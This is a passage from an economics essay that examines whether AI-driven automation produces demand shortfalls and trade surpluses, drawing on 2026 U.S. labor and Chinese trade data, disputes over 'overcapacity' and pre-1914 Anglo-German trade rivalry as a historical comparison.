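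AI cannot explain most of that decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before modern AI existed. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. The drop of almost one percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026 may be the start of a new trend, but one quarter of data is not enough to tell.

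There is no sign of the mass unemployment that comes with a slump. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November and that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. But employers as a whole cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

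The unemployment rate makes the labor market look healthier than it is, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by about a million over the year. If all of those people had stayed and failed to find jobs, the rate would have been roughly half a percentage point higher. But many may have retired or left the country, which would reduce the supply of workers rather than the demand for them. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, takes that view and considers the economy "at or very near full employment".

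Prices rose by 3.7% over the year and hourly wages by 3%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. A record-low labor share, falling real wages, weak hiring and high inflation look rather like the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's boom. They also look like an economy with new tariffs and fewer workers, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. There is no sign of the later phase, in which interest rates are stuck at zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers struggling with elevated interest rates. The Federal Reserve therefore has room to cut, although doing so could push inflation higher.

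Studies of young workers give the best early evidence of displacement, but their findings conflict. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible drop in total employment there. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. Even the employment gap found in the United States is too limited to cause a national shortfall in spending, because people in their early twenties earn a small share of all wages.

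For now, investment is making up for any shortfall in demand. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) credits the surge in spending on information technology, particularly AI, with helping to keep world growth at a projected 3.3%. Both optimists and pessimists would expect this while the investment surge lasts.

### When every country automates

A single country can export its shortfall, but the world as a whole cannot, because one country's surplus is another's deficit. Imagine two countries, A and B, that are both like the economy in the first table. The results depend on how B responds:

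| | Only A automates, and B spends 13 more | Only A automates, and B spends no more | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's net exports | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B's net exports | −13 | −13 | 0 |
| Gap left in A | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gap left in B | 0 | 13 | 13 |

If B borrows from A and spends the money on A's goods, nobody loses a job, though B's debts grow. If B buys A's goods in place of its own, A has moved its unemployment to B. If both automate, neither can close its gap through trade. A could still take 5 in sales from B, but B's gap would then grow to 18. The surplus thesis predicts this kind of rivalry, in which each country can protect its workers only at the other's expense. But both could also spend more at home, and then neither would need the other's customers.

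Fornaro and Wolf's model assumes an economy with no foreign trade, so it describes the world as a whole better than any one country. If every large economy automated at once, interest rates would tend to fall everywhere, and countries whose rates had already reached zero would be the most tempted to seek customers abroad. The powers are unlikely to automate at the same speed, though, and the first to automate may be able to sell its excess output abroad for some years.

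Countries with lower labor shares do tend to export more relative to their imports. *Wage share and the current account* (Carrera, Rodríguez and Sardi, 2016) studied 60 countries between 1975 and 2011 and found that the current account balance tended to fall when the wage share rose, especially in developing economies. *Income distribution and the current account* (Behringer and van Treeck, 2018) found the same relationship in 20 countries between 1972 and 2007. But it also found that the balance fell when income became more concentrated among the richest households.

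Both findings matter for AI, which could lower the labor share and enrich a small elite at the same time. In an earlier version of the study, Behringer and van Treeck (2015) suggest possible reasons for the findings without choosing between them. Shareholders may not treat the profits that companies keep as income to spend, which raises national saving. Other households may borrow to keep up with conspicuous spending by the rich, which lowers it. AI would therefore push a country toward a surplus if its profits stayed inside companies, and perhaps toward a deficit if they reached a few big spenders. The American labor share has fallen by 11 points since 2000, and the United States has run deficits throughout, so a low labor share does not produce a surplus by itself.

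Recent models of automation in open economies mostly leave out the possibility that demand falls short of output. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a small country can rent as much capital as it wants at a world price. Automation draws in more capital, and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so the model rules out a shortage of demand by assumption. The model still suggests that a country may import more than it exports while it installs the machines it needs to automate, if foreigners supply or finance them. The surplus thesis neglects this possibility.

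*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models unemployment that occurs when machines replace workers and output stays the same, but not unemployment that occurs when customers stop buying. It does show another way automation can affect trade. If foreigners own the machines, they can take their profits home as goods. The host country then exports more than it imports because it owes the machines' owners a return, not because it has a glut. The simulation cannot show how large this surplus would be, because the modelers chose how much of the profit leaves the country and did not include an exchange rate.

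Governments might respond to these pressures by restricting capital flows between rival blocs. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) estimates that such a split would cause losses equivalent to 0.2% to 1.9% of consumption for the bloc that leads in AI and 1.4% to 6.5% for the bloc that lags, depending on how severe the split is. Both have a reason to avoid a split, but the leader would lose much less, so it could threaten one with some credibility.

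The evidence on the current AI boom is against the surplus thesis. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) used American data from 1993 to 2019 to separate technical progress that firms must buy new equipment to benefit from, because it makes equipment cheaper and better, from progress that raises productivity without such investment. After a typical advance in equipment, investment rose by about 2% within a year, and the current account deficit widened by about 0.2% of national output for several quarters. The AI boom could have a larger effect, because the United States imports about 90% of its high-technology equipment. By the simple accounting in *Trade in AI related products*, the American goods deficit in 2025 would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the boom.

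So the country spending most on AI is buying more from other countries than it sells to them. Fiori and colleagues expect broader productivity gains to follow the building phase, and in their data such gains barely moved the current account. That is reassuring, but those earlier gains may not have shifted income from workers to owners the way AI might.

The end of the boom would probably hurt equipment suppliers first. If American companies stopped building data centers, the United States would import less and its deficit would shrink, while chip and server makers in Taiwan and South Korea would have too few customers for what their factories can produce. Falling investment can also widen a surplus directly, as it has in China. A country that stops building but still has a low labor share has to raise consumption, find foreign buyers or accept higher unemployment.

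## How much of today's trade surplus comes from AI?

China already has falling investment and weak household spending, so its trade figures are a natural place to look for a surplus that AI has helped create. In November 2026 it exported goods worth $429.7 billion, 30.2% more than a year earlier, and imported $312.2 billion, 41.8% more, according to *11月出口同比高增30.2% 集成电路出口额高位回落* (2026) from the business news site Caixin (财新网). ABC News' *China’s trade surplus edges closer to last year’s record* (2026) put the month's surplus at $117.5 billion. The growth rates imply a surplus of about $110 billion in November 2025, so the surplus grew by only 7%, much more slowly than exports or imports.

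The first eleven months show the same pattern. Global Times' *China's foreign trade hit 4.99 trillion yuan in November* (2026) reported that, measured in yuan, exports grew by 18.1% to 28.87 trillion and imports by 24.6% to 20.93 trillion. That leaves a surplus of 7.94 trillion yuan, or $1.16 trillion, about 4% more than in the same months of 2025.

A few products account for much of the growth in exports. The values and growth rates below come from 劉 (2026), in *中國前11月外貿進出口49.8兆元人民幣 背後藏著新亮點*, a summary of the customs release, and the two columns of shares follow from them:

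| January to November 2026 | Exports, trillion yuan | Growth on a year earlier | Share of exports | Share of export growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.61 | 102.6% | 9% | 30% |
| Computers and parts | 2.04 | 55.4% | 7% | 16% |
| Cars | 1.31 | 45.6% | 5% | 9% |
| Clothing, toys and other labor-intensive goods | 3.79 | 2.5% | 13% | 2% |
| Everything else | 19.12 | 11% | 66% | 42% |

Because the yuan has strengthened, the growth rates are higher in dollars, at 112% for chips and 52% for vehicles. Chips and computers make up 16% of exports but produced 46% of the growth. Some of these products, such as ordinary laptops, have nothing to do with AI. Other exports also grew quickly for other reasons. In November, exports of refined oil rose by 89% and exports of ships by 45%, according to 财联社's *11月中国出口高增延续，集成电路同比倍增，成品油涨近九成* (2026).

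### Chips and servers

China's chip exports have boomed mostly because prices rose. AsiaOne's *China's $1.5t trade surplus raises stakes for Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the volume of chip exports grew by only 3.1% over the eleven months, so the average price roughly doubled. At the previous year's prices, those exports would have been worth about 1.33 trillion yuan instead of 2.61 trillion. Part of the increase may reflect a shift toward more expensive chips, but technology companies building data centers have also caused a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Unlike the manufacturers Hobson described, who cut their prices abroad, China's chip exporters have been charging twice as much for roughly the same number of chips.

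China also runs a trade deficit in chips. In the first quarter of 2026 it exported $72.6 billion of them and imported $128.2 billion, according to *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a monthly tracker from the Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The deficit of $55.6 billion was $8.1 billion larger than a year before, although exports had risen by 77%. Memory made up nearly two-thirds of chip exports in March, and the value of memory exports had tripled. Exports of processors and controllers, which do the computing, fell by 6.9%.

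Chips alone therefore reduce China's surplus. But China re-exports many imported chips inside servers and phones, so a fairer count should include finished equipment. The university's broader tracker, *中国高新技术产品贸易月度监测报告* (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室, 2026), put high-technology exports at $854.5 billion and imports at $740.0 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. The $114.5 billion difference was about a tenth of China's total surplus.

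High-technology exports grew by more than 40% in the same months of 2026. If high-technology imports grew by 36%, as China's imports of machinery and electronics did, this year's figure would be

854.5 × 1.40 − 740.0 × 1.36 ≈ $190 billion

or about a sixth of the total surplus. If those imports grew by 45%, it would be about $123 billion, or close to a tenth. AI hardware probably contributes something in that range, though the category fits badly. It includes phones and medical equipment that have little to do with AI, but it also subtracts imported chips that end up in cars.

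A fall in chip prices would not necessarily reduce the surplus much. It may weaken this source of export growth, according to Jacqueline Rong, chief China economist at BNP Paribas (quoted in China Money Network, 2026), but it would also shrink China's bill for imported chips.

AI hardware matters far more to some smaller exporters. Chips and electronics made up 80.4% of Taiwan's exports in 2025 and 58.8% of Singapore's, according to figures cited in *Section 301 Investigations of Acts, Policies, and Practices of Certain Economies* (Lincicome and Smitson, 2026).

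A breakdown by product shows which goods account for a surplus but not what caused it. The total surplus equals China's saving minus its investment. If memory chip prices had not risen, the yuan would probably be weaker and Chinese clothing and machinery would be cheaper abroad, so other exports might have made up much of the difference.

### Goods that robots make cheaper

Customs data don't record how a product was made, so trade figures cannot show whether AI has made Chinese cars or furniture cheaper. The usual substitute is to count robots. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and that domestic companies supply nearly 60% of them. *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When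 and Where Goods Are Made*, an essay on the website of TRAILS, an AI research institute at the University of Maryland, puts the number of robots operating in China at 295,000. That figure is so close to Zhang's that it is probably also a single year's installations rather than the total in operation.

China's yearly robot installations are large compared with other countries' but small compared with its workforce. If each new robot did the work of three people, a year's installations would replace 840,000 workers, less than 1% of the more than 100 million people who work in Chinese manufacturing. Over a decade that would add up to a great deal, but it cannot explain a sudden jump in exports. Many industrial robots also only repeat a programmed movement, which they could do long before modern AI. China's Ministry of Commerce reports that 57.7% of the country's larger industrial firms have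 installed digital equipment, but this figure does not measure how much more they produce with it.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI and robots had cut the price of all China's exports other than chips and computers by 1%, and that foreigners bought 2% more as a result. The value of those exports, now 24.2 trillion yuan, would rise by about 1%, an increase equal to 3% of the surplus. If prices fell by 5% and foreigners bought 10% more, the increase would equal about 14% of the surplus. These percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores any rise in imports or in the yuan. But it suggests that automation would have to cut costs substantially across many industries to explain much of a surplus this large.

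Profits better indicate why Chinese goods are cheap. If automation were the main reason, costs would fall along with prices and firms would stay profitable. If weak demand were the main reason, prices would fall faster than costs and firms would lose money. USTR noted in its March investigation notice that Chinese export prices fell in 2025 while net exports reached a record volume, and that a growing number of Chinese firms were unprofitable or could not cover their interest payments.

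AsiaOne reports a similar account from Ryan Rong, who helps run a sheet-metal factory in Shenzhen. Rong sees 20 or 30 factories competing for almost every order, with some bidding below cost to win it. The factory's revenue is half its peak, so Rong wants to sell only in foreign markets. This suggests weak demand, but losses do not rule out automation, because firms that all automate can compete away their savings, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model predicts.

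### Excess that predates the AI boom

Cars fit the surplus thesis much better than chips do. Car sales in China fell 23.1% in November from a year earlier, while exports rose 46.7%, and AsiaOne reports that the home market is heading for its worst year since 2014. The China Automobile Dealers Association expects the country to export 12 million cars in 2026, up from about one million in 2019. Car exports are worth 1.31 trillion yuan, or 16% of the surplus, before subtracting the cars China imports. Cars may add as much to the surplus as all high-technology trade does.

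Overcapacity in several of these industries predates the current AI boom. By USTR's figures, China produced 1.9 times as many lithium-ion batteries as it installed in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. After 2016, Beijing shut down more than 150 million tonnes of surplus steel capacity, according to Xu. Exports of labor-intensive goods, many from industries China has dominated for decades, are still worth nearly half as much as the entire trade surplus.

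Foreign demand has also increased China's exports of some of these goods. War in Iran led buyers to look for alternatives to oil and gas, which helped sales of electric cars, batteries and wind turbines. Some carmakers may have rushed shipments to Europe before a limit on Chinese hybrids took effect on December 1. Feng Lin, an analyst whom 劉 quotes, does not rule out this explanation. AI may have helped too, by attracting buyers to Chinese cars with driver-assistance software, but trade statistics do not record that contribution.

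The $1.16 trillion figure covers only goods, so it excludes any AI services sold below cost. Much of the AI that China supplies to foreign users is free. The Ministry of Commerce counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models. Free downloads earn no export revenue, and they are hard to call sales below cost because a model is expensive to train but almost free to copy. Free models may still take customers from American companies, but the effect would appear as lower American service exports rather than a larger Chinese surplus.

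### Why factories outrun their customers

Zhang traces much of China's excess capacity to the incentives of local officials. For decades their superiors have rewarded them for meeting investment and output targets, not for earning good returns. State banks keep lending, and each province tries to build its own leading companies in the industries that Beijing favors. Recently, for example, at least 45 localities have announced industrial parks for drones, offering tax breaks, subsidies and cheap offices. If each of the 45 built enough capacity to supply 5% of the national market, together they would have more than twice the capacity it needs.

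Subsidies explain less of China's overcapacity than American officials suggest. China's Ministry of Commerce argues that they do not necessarily lead to excess capacity, and points out that the United States and the European Union also subsidize industry heavily. Xu found that China had cut direct subsidies in many industries, including electric cars, and that overcapacity persisted even in textiles, which receive little official support. But Xu still holds the government partly responsible, because state-directed loans keep firms open that would otherwise close. In its document, the ministry also mentions action against "non-compliant practices in some localities" (Wu, 2026, *China pushes back against Western overcapacity claims in new document*), a small admission that local support has broken the rules.

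Some factories were reasonable investments until demand at home weakened. China's property slump is in its fifth year, and about 70% of household wealth is in real estate. Urban income growth has slowed, and many young people are out of work. A carmaker that built a plant for a growing home market now has to find buyers abroad. Those exports then reduce the pressure on Beijing to address weak demand at home. According to AsiaOne, strong foreign sales have kept economic growth on target, and policymakers have shown little urgency about weak demand. In December the country's leaders called for more domestic demand, but they also promised to keep modernizing factories.

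Xu argued that rivalry between governments also leads them to build ahead of demand. For example, the American CHIPS Act, the European Chips Act and China's "Big Fund" all support semiconductors at the same time. Lincicome and Smitson describe how Intel used CHIPS Act money for a "shell-first" strategy, in which it put up factory buildings ahead of demand and left them empty until it needed them. Xu thinks this period differs from earlier gluts partly because it affects both old and new industries and the large economies are acting at once.

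Automation could make such gluts last longer. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who wrote the essay that TRAILS carries, warn that the United States, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea all support AI-enabled manufacturing. If firms in every country buy expensive machines, they may have to keep producing whatever the state of demand. The reasoning is easier to see with two imaginary plants that have the same total cost but divide it differently:

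| Cost per unit | Automated plant | Plant with more workers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings, already paid for | $60 | $30 |
| Wages, materials and power | $30 | $60 |
| Total | $90 | $90 |
| Loss if it runs when the price is $50 | $40 | $40 |
| Loss if it stops | $60 | $30 |
| Choice | Keep running | Stop |

When the price falls to $50, the plant with more workers reduces its losses by laying them off. The automated plant loses less by continuing to produce than by shutting down, so it keeps supplying the market and the price stays low. A government may keep the automated plant open even longer for security or employment reasons.

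Aaronson and Moreno present this as a warning and do not estimate how likely it is. They also expect AI to help firms respond to changes in what customers want, which is a reason to doubt the warning. A robot that can switch from making car doors to making refrigerator doors is less likely to add to a glut of cars. But flexible machines would help little if demand were weak for everything at once.

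Zhang argues that causation runs the other way, with overcapacity helping China adopt AI. Price wars quickly put cheap cars, drones and robots into use, and AI needs such machines to run on and learn from. More than 60% of the electric cars sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra charge, and each car collects data on its surroundings and its driver's reactions. The drone maker DJI recently cut prices by more than 20% across its online stores in China, and its drones now spray about a third of the country's farmland. Meituan, a food-delivery company, has made more than 600,000 deliveries by drone.

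Zhang's argument is convincing about adoption, but Zhang gives no evidence that adoption makes the AI better. Data matters less if dozens of rival carmakers each keep their own, and companies that lose money on every car have less to spend on software. The drop in car sales at home also means fewer new Chinese cars are collecting data on Chinese roads. If Zhang is still right, Beijing has a reason to tolerate overcapacity despite its cost, and Washington has a reason, largely unrelated to jobs, to worry about cheap cars.

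### The dispute over the word

Washington's case for the tariffs it proposed in November depends heavily on the claim that many healthy sectors use about 80% of their capacity. USTR estimated that the world's manufacturers use between 75.0% and 75.9%, and treated the gap as a sign that supply exceeds demand. Lincicome and Smitson traced the 80% figure back through a presidential proclamation on steel to two Commerce Department reports, which relied on three news articles. One article attributed the figure to unnamed analysts, and another did not mention it.

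The standard does not suit even the industry it came from. Over ten years, American makers of primary metals, including steel, used an average of 68.6% of their capacity, while makers of petroleum products used 85.6%. American manufacturing as a whole has averaged about 78%. Lincicome and Smitson work for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes tariffs, but anyone can check these figures and the footnotes.

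Menzie Chinn made two further objections on Econbrowser. Chinn looked for "excess capacity" in a textbook on international economics and did not find it, but a real problem can lack a textbook entry. The stronger objection is that several American industries export while using less than 80% of their capacity, so by USTR's test the United States would have excess capacity too.

Changing the benchmark would not solve this, because Chinese and American factories use nearly the same share of their capacity. Almost any benchmark would show excess capacity in both countries or in neither. Xu uses 85%, the level at which economists consider capacity tight, and the United States, the European Union and China are all below it. The rates are also not strictly comparable, because the Federal Reserve divides an index of output by an index of capacity, whereas European statisticians survey managers.

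USTR also treats idle factories abroad as evidence of foreign excess, but idle factories in the United States as evidence of the harm it causes. Both could be true if subsidized foreign goods had displaced American ones, but the notice contains little evidence about causes. Global Trade Alert, a trade policy monitoring group whose analysis Chinn quotes, counted 33 indicators of excess capacity in the notice but only seven specific policies that might be responsible. For ten of the 16 economies then under investigation, it found that the notice listed symptoms but no cause. Economists Emily Blanchard, Kyle Handley and Stan Veuger, whom Lincicome and Smitson cite, found no statistically significant link between a country's trade surplus and its use of capacity. If anything, surplus countries used more of their capacity, which makes sense because exports keep factories busy.

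Beijing is right that a surplus does not prove overcapacity. People's Daily's *Does large exports and a big surplus equal 'overcapacity'?* (2026) points out that American companies export about 80% of their chips, that Boeing sells about two-thirds of its airliners outside North America, and that the European Union had a surplus of $92.2 billion in cars in 2025. Boeing's exports don't suggest that it has too many factories, because its customers wait years for their planes. Rong's competitors, however, take orders at a loss. Beijing's examples don't show whether Chinese firms can cover their costs.

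The ministry's figures support its case less than it suggests. It says advanced and fast-growing economies normally use 75% to 80% of their capacity, and China's 74.4% is just below that range. Over the past three years, Chinese carmakers have used an average of 73.3% of their capacity, compared with 76.9% for makers of computers and communications equipment. This small difference is consistent with a glut of cars and strong demand for AI hardware.

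The weakest part of the document is the ministry's denial that Chinese households spend too little. The ministry notes that China's retail sales are 1.7 times America's after adjusting for prices. But China has about four times as many people, so its sales per person are around 40% of the American level, and neither figure shows whether spending keeps up with production. The ministry attributes slower retail growth to a healthy shift toward services. But it also describes a section of the latest five-year plan devoted to raising domestic demand, which would be a strange priority if demand were already adequate.

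The ministry argues more convincingly that China's surplus is moderate relative to its economy. The current account surplus is about 3.7% of national output, while Germany's and Japan's have often exceeded 6%. But China's economy is so large that even a moderate surplus by this measure can be more than foreign manufacturers can absorb. By USTR's count, China's goods surplus made up nearly 70% of all the world's goods surpluses in 2025.

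The industry-by-industry test that Mayr and colleagues used is sounder than a single utilization rate because it also checks for weak producers that stay open. Memory chips would clearly count as healthy by that test in 2026, while Chinese cars and sheet metal might well not. But more careful measurement may have little effect on policy. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a China specialist at the consultancy Ankura, predicted in ABC News' *China hits back at criticism over excess industrial capacity* (2026) that Beijing's arguments would be ignored because economic conditions have made it "politically untenable to do nothing" about Chinese imports.

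## Did rivalry over markets cause past wars?

British manufacturers complained about cheap German goods in the 1890s, much as American manufacturers now complain about Chinese goods, and Britain and Germany went to war in 1914. Japan lost export markets in the 1930s and later attacked the United States. Americans feared Japanese exports in the 1980s, but that dispute ended in quotas and a chip agreement. The three cases show how far countries have moved through the sequence of overcapacity, exports, closed markets, security fears and armed crisis. However, a war that follows a trade dispute may have started for other reasons.

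### Foreign investment and armies before 1914

In *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I*, Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu (2020) make the best statistical case for an economic origin of the First World War. They tested the part of Hobson's theory in which the savings of the rich, rather than unsold goods, drive a country to expand abroad.

In their model, only the rich save. Credit markets work badly, so some of the rich find only poor investments at home and can earn more abroad. But a foreign government may default on its bonds or seize a railway. Soldiers and warships make that less likely, so they raise what investors can expect to earn. Let R be the return abroad, ρ the part of it that merely compensates for risk, and W military spending. S is what investors gain by putting their money abroad instead of at home. The government chooses W to make the following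 as large as possible:

S(R − ρ(W)) − W

It stops arming when one more pound spent adds exactly one pound to investors' gains:

−ρ′(W) × S′(R − ρ(W)) = 1

Here −ρ′(W) is the reduction in risk that the last pound buys, and S′ works out to be the amount invested abroad. The same fleet is therefore worth more to a country with more to protect. The invented figures below hold foreign investment fixed for simplicity:

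| Spending on the navy | Cut in the yearly return lost to risk | Gain on £500 million abroad | Gain on £1,000 million abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First £1 million | 0.4 points | £2 million | £4 million |
| Second £1 million | 0.2 points | £1 million | £2 million |
| Third £1 million | 0.1 points | £0.5 million | £1 million |
| Fourth £1 million | 0.05 points | £0.25 million | £0.5 million |

A country with £500 million invested abroad stops spending on arms at £2 million, and one with £1,000 million invested abroad stops at £3 million. Inequality leads to more arms spending because it shifts income to people who save, and they invest part of their savings abroad.

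The basic model has only one imperial power, so it explains why a lender would arm against its debtors but not why two lenders would fight each other. Hauner and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for militarization and "not war itself". The model also treats the country as a single investor. In practice, taxpayers shared the cost of the ships while the rich collected the returns, so investors may have wanted even more arms than the model predicts.

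The evidence for the theory is strongest in Britain. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth. Britain's net foreign assets (what its residents owned abroad minus what foreigners owned in Britain) grew from 83% of national output in 1870 to 181% in 1913. Foreign and imperial assets made up at least a fifth of the estates wealthy Britons left throughout the period from 1870 to 1902. In Paris, foreign assets grew from 7% of the wealth people left at death in 1872 to 21% in 1912, and the richest Parisians owned almost all of these assets.

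These investments also paid well. From 1870 to 1913, British investors earned about 1.9 percentage points a year more on foreign bonds than on domestic ones, and Germans earned about 1.4 points more. In the British data, foreign bonds still did better after Hauner and colleagues adjusted for how much returns had fluctuated. But such an adjustment can miss the risk of rare disasters, such as the Bolsheviks' repudiation of Russia's debts to French savers in 1918.

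Germany fits less well. Income inequality in Prussia, its largest state, was 32 just before the war, on a scale from 0 (equal incomes) to 100 (one person receives everything). The figure for Germany today is 31. Hauner and colleagues suspect that the Prussian figure is low because the data are patchy. Germany's net foreign assets reached about half of national output by the mid-1880s and then stopped growing relative to output, more than a decade before its great naval build-up began in 1898.

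Hauner and colleagues then estimated two relationships, the first between inequality and foreign assets. Each additional point of income inequality was associated with foreign assets that were higher by about 8% of output, or about 6% when they compared each country only with its own past. They had just 27 observations, from Britain, Germany and the United States. They also measured inequality by the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth, with France in place of Germany. That estimate fell from 12% to less than 1% when they compared each country only with its own past, so most of the link with wealth inequality came from lasting differences among the three countries, which could have had many causes.

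The estimate for armies uses 184 yearly observations between 1870 and 1913 from six countries: Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. Milanovic calculated in a summary for the website ProMarket that when foreign assets rose by 10% of national output, the army tended to be about 5% larger relative to the population. For Britain, that would mean an army growing from 0.88% to about 0.92% of the population. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for income, total wealth and democracy, and it also held for warships.

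The sample leaves out Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia, where the war began. Hauner and colleagues call their correlations "suggestive" because the data are sparse and causation could run either way. Milanovic adds that national pride and power often drove imperial policy, and that the evidence does not show that the war was inevitable.

Hauner and colleagues also doubt that customers for goods were worth fighting over, since most countries outside Europe were too poor to buy much. So even if they are right about 1914, their evidence has little bearing on Chinese manufacturers looking for customers.

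Their clearest evidence that force helped investors comes from South Africa, where Britain conquered the Transvaal and the Orange Free State in the Boer War of 1899–1902. Before the war, both paid more to borrow than the neighboring British colonies. Afterward, their interest rates fell by about two percentage points relative to those neighbors. But the comparison covers only four provinces, and it leaves out the cost of the war, the most expensive Britain fought between Napoleon's time and 1914.

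### The critics of the economic explanation

The most thorough rebuttal is *Did inequality cause the First World War?* by Pseudoerasmus, a blogger on economic history, which disputes each step from inequality to war. Britain imported more goods than it exported in every year from at least 1870, so its spare savings came from shipping, insurance and the returns on earlier investments, not from selling an industrial surplus. Pseudoerasmus also cites research that attributes perhaps two-thirds of the flow of British capital abroad to age differences between populations, because the countries that borrowed had many more children to support. Russia, Italy and Japan all expanded while borrowing more abroad than they lent, so building an empire did not require surplus savings.

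The powers also usually let each other's investors in. Most French investment in Africa went to Egypt, which Britain controlled, even though the two countries nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Much of the growth in French investment in Africa in the 1890s came from South African mines. In 1905, Deutsche Bank and the largely French-owned Imperial Ottoman Bank agreed that each would offer the other a quarter of the contracts it won. In 1910, India sent 38% of its raw cotton exports to Japan and only 6% to Britain, even though it was supposedly a captive supplier.

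Pseudoerasmus argues that gunboats protected lenders of every nationality. In December 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy together blockaded Venezuela, which had stopped paying its debts. Hauner and colleagues cite the blockade to show that creditors resorted to force, but it also fits Pseudoerasmus's argument. If one country's navy makes all foreign loans safer, lenders have a reason to share the work of enforcing repayment, much as Kautsky expected.

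Hauner and colleagues can answer the point about geography. They count trade routes and informal influence as part of empire, so British investments in Argentina could still have depended on the Royal Navy. But under a definition that broad, almost any foreign investment can count as evidence for the theory. They also have no comparable explanation for why the powers settled most of their colonial quarrels peacefully.

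The historian A. J. P. Taylor, in *Economic Imperialism*, thought Hobson and Lenin had cause and effect backward. France pressed reluctant bankers to invest in Morocco to prepare the way for political control. The bankers expected to lose their money and did. Britain's representative in Egypt, Lord Cromer, likewise promoted investment there to strengthen British rule. Taylor found that British imperialists measured success by "Power, not Profit".

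This could also explain the link between foreign assets and armies, since a government that wants power may both enlarge its army and push its investors abroad. But Taylor also admits that the imperialists talked about securing new markets, and adds only that they were mistaken. They could still have fought for those markets, because a government can fight for a market that turns out to be worthless.

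### German goods in British markets

Of the three cases, Anglo-German trade before 1914 looks most like today's quarrel with China. In *Made in Germany* (1896), excerpted in German History in Documents and Images, Ernest Edwin Williams accused Germany of "a deliberate and deadly rivalry" and of stealing British manufacturing secrets. British steelmakers complained that tariffs protected their German competitors at home and so let them sell below cost in Britain. According to Siak's *Germanophilism in Britain* (1997), German steel output grew from 2.3 million tons in 1890 to 14 million in 1914, while Britain's grew from 3.6 million to 6.5 million.

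The politician Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for protective tariffs in 1903, but his side lost the general election of January 1906 heavily, and Britain kept its market open. By 1913 Britain bought goods worth £80.4 million from Germany, about twice what it sold there. Germany was still Britain's second-largest export market, after India. Of the 40 international cartels that existed before the First World War, 22 were between British and German firms, including makers of explosives.

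The businesses with the most at stake did not want war. Siak reports that London's financiers and much of British business opposed entering the war as late as August 1, 1914, three days before Britain did so. Some historians have still given trade a leading role, including Ross Hoffman, who argued in 1933 that German competition was the chief cause of friction between Britain and Germany. Siak thinks the crisis of July 1914 had little directly to do with the two countries, because it started in the Balkans. He accepts, though, that Germany's industrial growth made it look more threatening to British ministers. On that reading, British leaders were more worried that Germany could become strong enough to dominate Europe than that Britain was losing steel sales.

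The financiers' fears about trade also turned out to be somewhat exaggerated. Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, found that the warring countries replaced much of their lost trade with other suppliers and customers. This was costly, but less so than the war's other losses by a wide margin. The finding weakens the claim that the prospect of losing trade is itself a powerful deterrent, at least where substitutes exist.

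### Who chose war in 1914

Businessmen did not make the decision to go to war in 1914. Pseudoerasmus cites research which found that German leaders did not consult bankers or industrialists in the final deliberations. In *Myths of the Great War*, the economic historian Mark Harrison writes that leaders in every capital were thinking about a struggle for power, not the gains from commerce.

Germany's calculations before the First World War had an economic side. Tooze, in *Capitalist Peace or Capitalist War?*, stresses German alarm at Russia's rapid growth. In 1913 Germany raised its peacetime army from 736,000 men to 890,000. Russia responded with a program to add 800,000 men by 1917, and some in Berlin preferred to fight before it was complete. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and it would have existed even if Germany had not competed for export markets.

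Closed markets may have mattered more between Austria-Hungary and Serbia than between Britain and Germany. Tooze points out that after years of trade wars, Austria-Hungary had almost nothing to lose economically by attacking Serbia. A restraint on war had disappeared, even though there was no glut. He also reports a finding that the powers with close trade ties usually settled their crises peacefully, while the Balkan states, which traded little, often fought.

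Tooze also describes how the economic boom that came with trade raised wages, which made soldiers more expensive. Britain, which had no conscription, could send only six divisions to France in 1914, too few to deter a German attack. If this is right, prosperity made European countries less warlike at home but also less able to deter each other from attacking.

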